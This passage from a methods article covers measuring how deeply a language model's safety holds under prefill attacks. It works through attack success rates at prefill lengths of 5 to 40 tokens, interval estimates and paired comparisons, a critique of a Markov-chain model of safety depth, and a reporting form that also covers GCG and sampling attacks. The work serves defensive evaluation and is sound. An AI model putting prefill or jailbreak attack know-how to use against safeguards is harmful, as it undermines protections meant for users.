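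The last number in the table requires a stated safety level, such as an attack success rate of at most 5%. The tester reports the largest tested k for which the model meets that level at k and at every shorter tested length. For the recovery-trained model, the result is at least 40 tokens at a level of 5%, 20 tokens at 4% and 10 tokens at 3%, so the number cannot be interpreted without the level. It is still the best of the six numbers because it is close to Qi and colleagues' definition of deep alignment, which also covers every k up to some limit, and because a good result at one length cannot make up for a bad one at another. Reporting the worst point as well would show how badly the model does once the level no longer holds.

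Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate estimates some underlying quantity, and that comparing two rates makes sense only if those quantities are comparable. In one of their examples, a published paper compared a new attack's 89% success rate with an older attack's 31%. The new attack's result was selected from 392 responses per request, while the older attack's came from a single response. The same problem would arise if one report gave the mean over 5 to 40 tokens from single samples and another gave the worst point up to 500 tokens from the best of five samples.

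Some researchers summarise depth from token probabilities instead. Kumar and colleagues average the suppression of harmful tokens over positions 20 to 100. *AlphaAlign* (2025) adds up the probability that a chosen keyword starts at each position in a window of the answer, and describes the sum as a heuristic score that can exceed 1. A keyword with a probability of 0.1 at each of ten positions gets the same score as one that is certain to start at a single position, but if the positions were independent, the first keyword would appear at least once in only 65% of answers. Both measures are useful alongside a curve, but neither is a rate of harmful answers.

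### The uncertainty of each rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the requests in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that the tester could have used. For a rate p measured on n requests, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n),

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. With 330 requests and a rate of 50%, this gives 5.4 percentage points either way. Miller recommends printing the number of questions and the standard error with every score.

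The formula works badly for rates near zero. If none of the requests succeeds, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the tester had proved that the attack never works. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

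[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For a rate of 3.4% on 330 requests, the Wilson interval is 1.9% to 6.0%, while the simpler formula gives 1.4% to 5.4%. For a rate of 0%, the Wilson interval extends up to 1.2%. Applied to Qi and colleagues' results, it gives:

| Prefill length (k) | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% (36.9–47.5) | 2.8% (1.5–5.2) |
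| 10 | 51.5% (46.1–56.8) | 2.9% (1.6–5.3) |
| 20 | 56.1% (50.7–61.4) | 3.4% (1.9–6.0) |
| 40 | 57.0% (51.6–62.2) | 4.5% (2.7–7.3) |

These intervals are a little too wide, because they assume one answer per request and Qi and colleagues averaged three runs. The excess depends on how much the requests differ in difficulty. Miller works through a case in which the requests' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. In that case, three answers per request would reduce the margin at 50% from 5.4 points to 4.0, and no number of answers could reduce it below 3.1. The intervals also leave out the judge's errors, which need the separate correction described earlier.

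The intervals weaken the claim that the recovery-trained model meets the 5% level up to 40 tokens. Its measured rates are all below 5%, but the upper end of the interval is above 5% even at k = 5. The data support a level of 10% at every tested length. If the measured rate is 4.5%, a tester needs more than 7,000 requests to bring the upper end below 5%. A small test set therefore cannot support a strict safety level unless the model almost never fails.

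Results for individual categories of harm are even less certain. HEx-PHI has an average of 30 requests in each of its 11 categories, and a 50% rate measured on 30 requests has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

### Repeated runs and the choice of requests

Qi and colleagues report each rate with its standard deviation over three runs. At 40 tokens, they give 57.0% ± 0.4, but the interval in the table is more than 10 points wide. A reader could easily misread the ± 0.4 as meaning that the true rate is within a point of 57%.

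The two figures measure different things. Wang points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) that repeating a test on the same requests shows how much the answers vary, but not how much the result depends on which requests are chosen. If a model always gave the same answer to the same request, every run would produce the same rate and the standard deviation would be zero. A different set of 330 requests would still give a different rate, because some requests are easier to attack than others.

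This mistake seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, so the correct error bars would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

### Comparing lengths and models in pairs

When a tester uses the same requests at every length, the rates rise and fall together. A set with many easy requests will raise the rate at both 5 and 10 tokens, so the difference between the two rates is more certain than either rate. Comparing the separate intervals for each rate doesn't account for this.

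The paired method looks at how each request changes. If b requests become harmful at the greater length and c become safe, the difference between the rates is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Between 5 and 10 tokens, the original model's rate rose by 9.4 points, or about 31 requests. Treating the two tests as independent gives a margin of error of 7.6 points. If 41 responses changed from safe to harmful and 10 changed from harmful to safe, comparing the same data request by request would reduce the margin to 4.1 points.

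The small rise after recovery training, from 2.8% to 4.5%, is harder to judge. It is an increase from about 9 harmful responses to about 15. If six responses became harmful and none became safe, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If seven became harmful and one became safe, the chance would be 7%. The published averages are the same in both cases, so readers cannot tell whether the rise is likely to be real.

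Pairing also helps when comparing models. Wang found across many benchmarks that the standard error of a paired difference between two models is usually about the same as that of one model's score. Without pairing, it would be about 1.4 times as large. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, the difference between two models had to be about 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing, and 8 with pairing. Combining pairing with averaging many answers to each question lowered the threshold to 2 to 4 points.

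Pairing does not remove errors that the judge makes more often on one model than another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true rate, 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge still reports 60% for one model and 46% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

A tester can estimate the uncertainty of a half-harm length or an area by resampling, since there is no simple formula for it. The computer draws 330 requests at random from the original 330, allowing repeats, and recalculates the summary number. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. When a request is drawn, all its lengths and answers must stay together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* likewise keeps paraphrases of one question together, because they are not independent.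 If many resampled curves never reach 50%, the upper end of the half-harm interval is "over 40".

### Safety depth as one position

Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, define safety depth differently, as a designated position in the output where the model refuses, and ask how far training can push that position into the output.

They describe the model as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. A language model fits this description exactly if a state is all the text so far, but the number of states is then enormous, while their worked examples have only two or three states.

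Training step t adds αγᵗB to the probabilities, where B sets which moves become more or less likely, α is the learning rate, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps smaller. Kao and colleagues call a refusal state δ-absorbing if the chance of leaving it is at most δ. Each refusal position r has a minimum learning rate and a minimum number of steps, and the largest safety depth r* is the last position for which training exceeds both. In one example, the minimum learning rate is 0.06 for position 1 and 0.08 for position 2. With enough steps, a rate of 0.075 gives r* = 1 and 0.09 gives r* = 2.

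Within this simplified model, a developer can use r* to determine which refusal positions a given amount of training can make stable. This value does not measure how a finished language model behaves after a harmful start. A depth test checks whether the model reaches a refusal after such a start, while the theorem is about whether it stays in a refusal once there. In the two-state example, training leaves the chance of moving from ordinary text to a refusal unchanged at 0.2.

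Kao and colleagues also assume that a refusal is permanent once it begins, but in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, real models often continued harmful text inserted after a refusal.

Reporting depth as a single position can also hide failures at earlier positions. Suppose the two learning-rate thresholds were swapped, with 0.08 for position 1 and 0.06 for position 2. A rate of 0.075 would then give r* = 2, even though position 1 had not met its threshold. The paper states that every position up to r* is covered, but this follows only if the thresholds never decrease from one position to the next.

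The mathematics needs correcting because it can produce probabilities above 1. In the two-state example, the probability of staying in the refusal starts at 0.70, rises to 0.77 and 0.84 in the first two steps, and exceeds 1 at the sixth, although the theorem calls for 65 steps. Kao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and rescale the probabilities in their numerical experiments.

Their tests on real models measure average safety scores on HEx-PHI, not r*. They trained three small models with refusals in different places. Google's Gemma 2B scored 0.42 with refusals at the start, 0.46 with refusals at random depths, and 0.61 with their own method, which rotates the order of the phrases in the training examples. These scores are evidence that the method made Gemma 2B safer, but they are not broken down by prefill length. The later conference version, *Safety Depth in Large Language Models*,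 reports better safety scores on six models and argues that combining several models can compensate for shallow alignment in each.

A report can avoid confusion by stating the measured depth separately from where refusals appeared in the training data. Qi and colleagues trained their model on refusals that began after up to 100 harmful tokens, and tested it with prefills of up to 40 tokens.

### A reporting form

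The form below covers the choices that can change a depth curve. The middle column shows the entries for Qi and colleagues' prefill test, and the last column lists the information a reader would still need.

| Item | Qi and colleagues | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model and template | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after recovery training; temperature 0.9, top-p 0.6 | Results both with and without the official system prompt |
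| Harmful text | 330 HEx-PHI requests; answers by a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo | Answers by a second author; where each answer first gives harmful information |
| Prefill lengths | 5, 10, 20 and 40 tokens | A baseline from the same run; lengths of 1 to 3 tokens; lengths beyond the 100 used in training |
| Scoring window | GPT-4 graded the outputs | How many outputs reached the length limit |
| Judge and its error | GPT-4; only the highest of five grades counted as harmful | Error rates on prefilled answers, for each model and length |
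| Uncertainty | Standard deviation over three runs | Intervals for the choice of requests; paired comparisons |
| Recovery | Not measured | Recovery rate; harmful tokens before the turn; relapse rate |
| Over-refusal | General ability only: AlpacaEval win rate of 51.8% before and 49.5% after | Refusals of harmless requests; harmless answers broken off after a prefill |
| Reasoning stage | None, since the model does not reason separately | Nothing |
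| Attacker's budget | One fixed opening per request at each length | Best result over many openings; an attacker who chooses tokens |

The form should include the attacker's budget because a low attack success rate against fixed openings may not hold against other attacks. The recovery-trained model averaged 3.4% on the prefill test. On the same HEx-PHI requests, Qi and colleagues measured 18.4% with the GCG attack and 11.3% when they kept the most harmful output from many sampling settings.

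Struppek and colleagues give a useful example of how to fill in the rows on the judge, the reasoning stage and the attacker. The largest gap in their form would be in the row for prefill lengths.

Testers should also publish a data file with one line for each continuation, listing the request's number, the prefill length, the sample number, the judge's label and the position where the model first turned away. The file doesn't need to include any harmful text. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define attack success ambiguously and leave its calculation out of their published code. They also found that others usually cannot correct the results without records this detailed. With the file, a reader could calculate any of the summary numbers above, compare prefill lengths in pairs and check whether a different safety level would change the conclusion.
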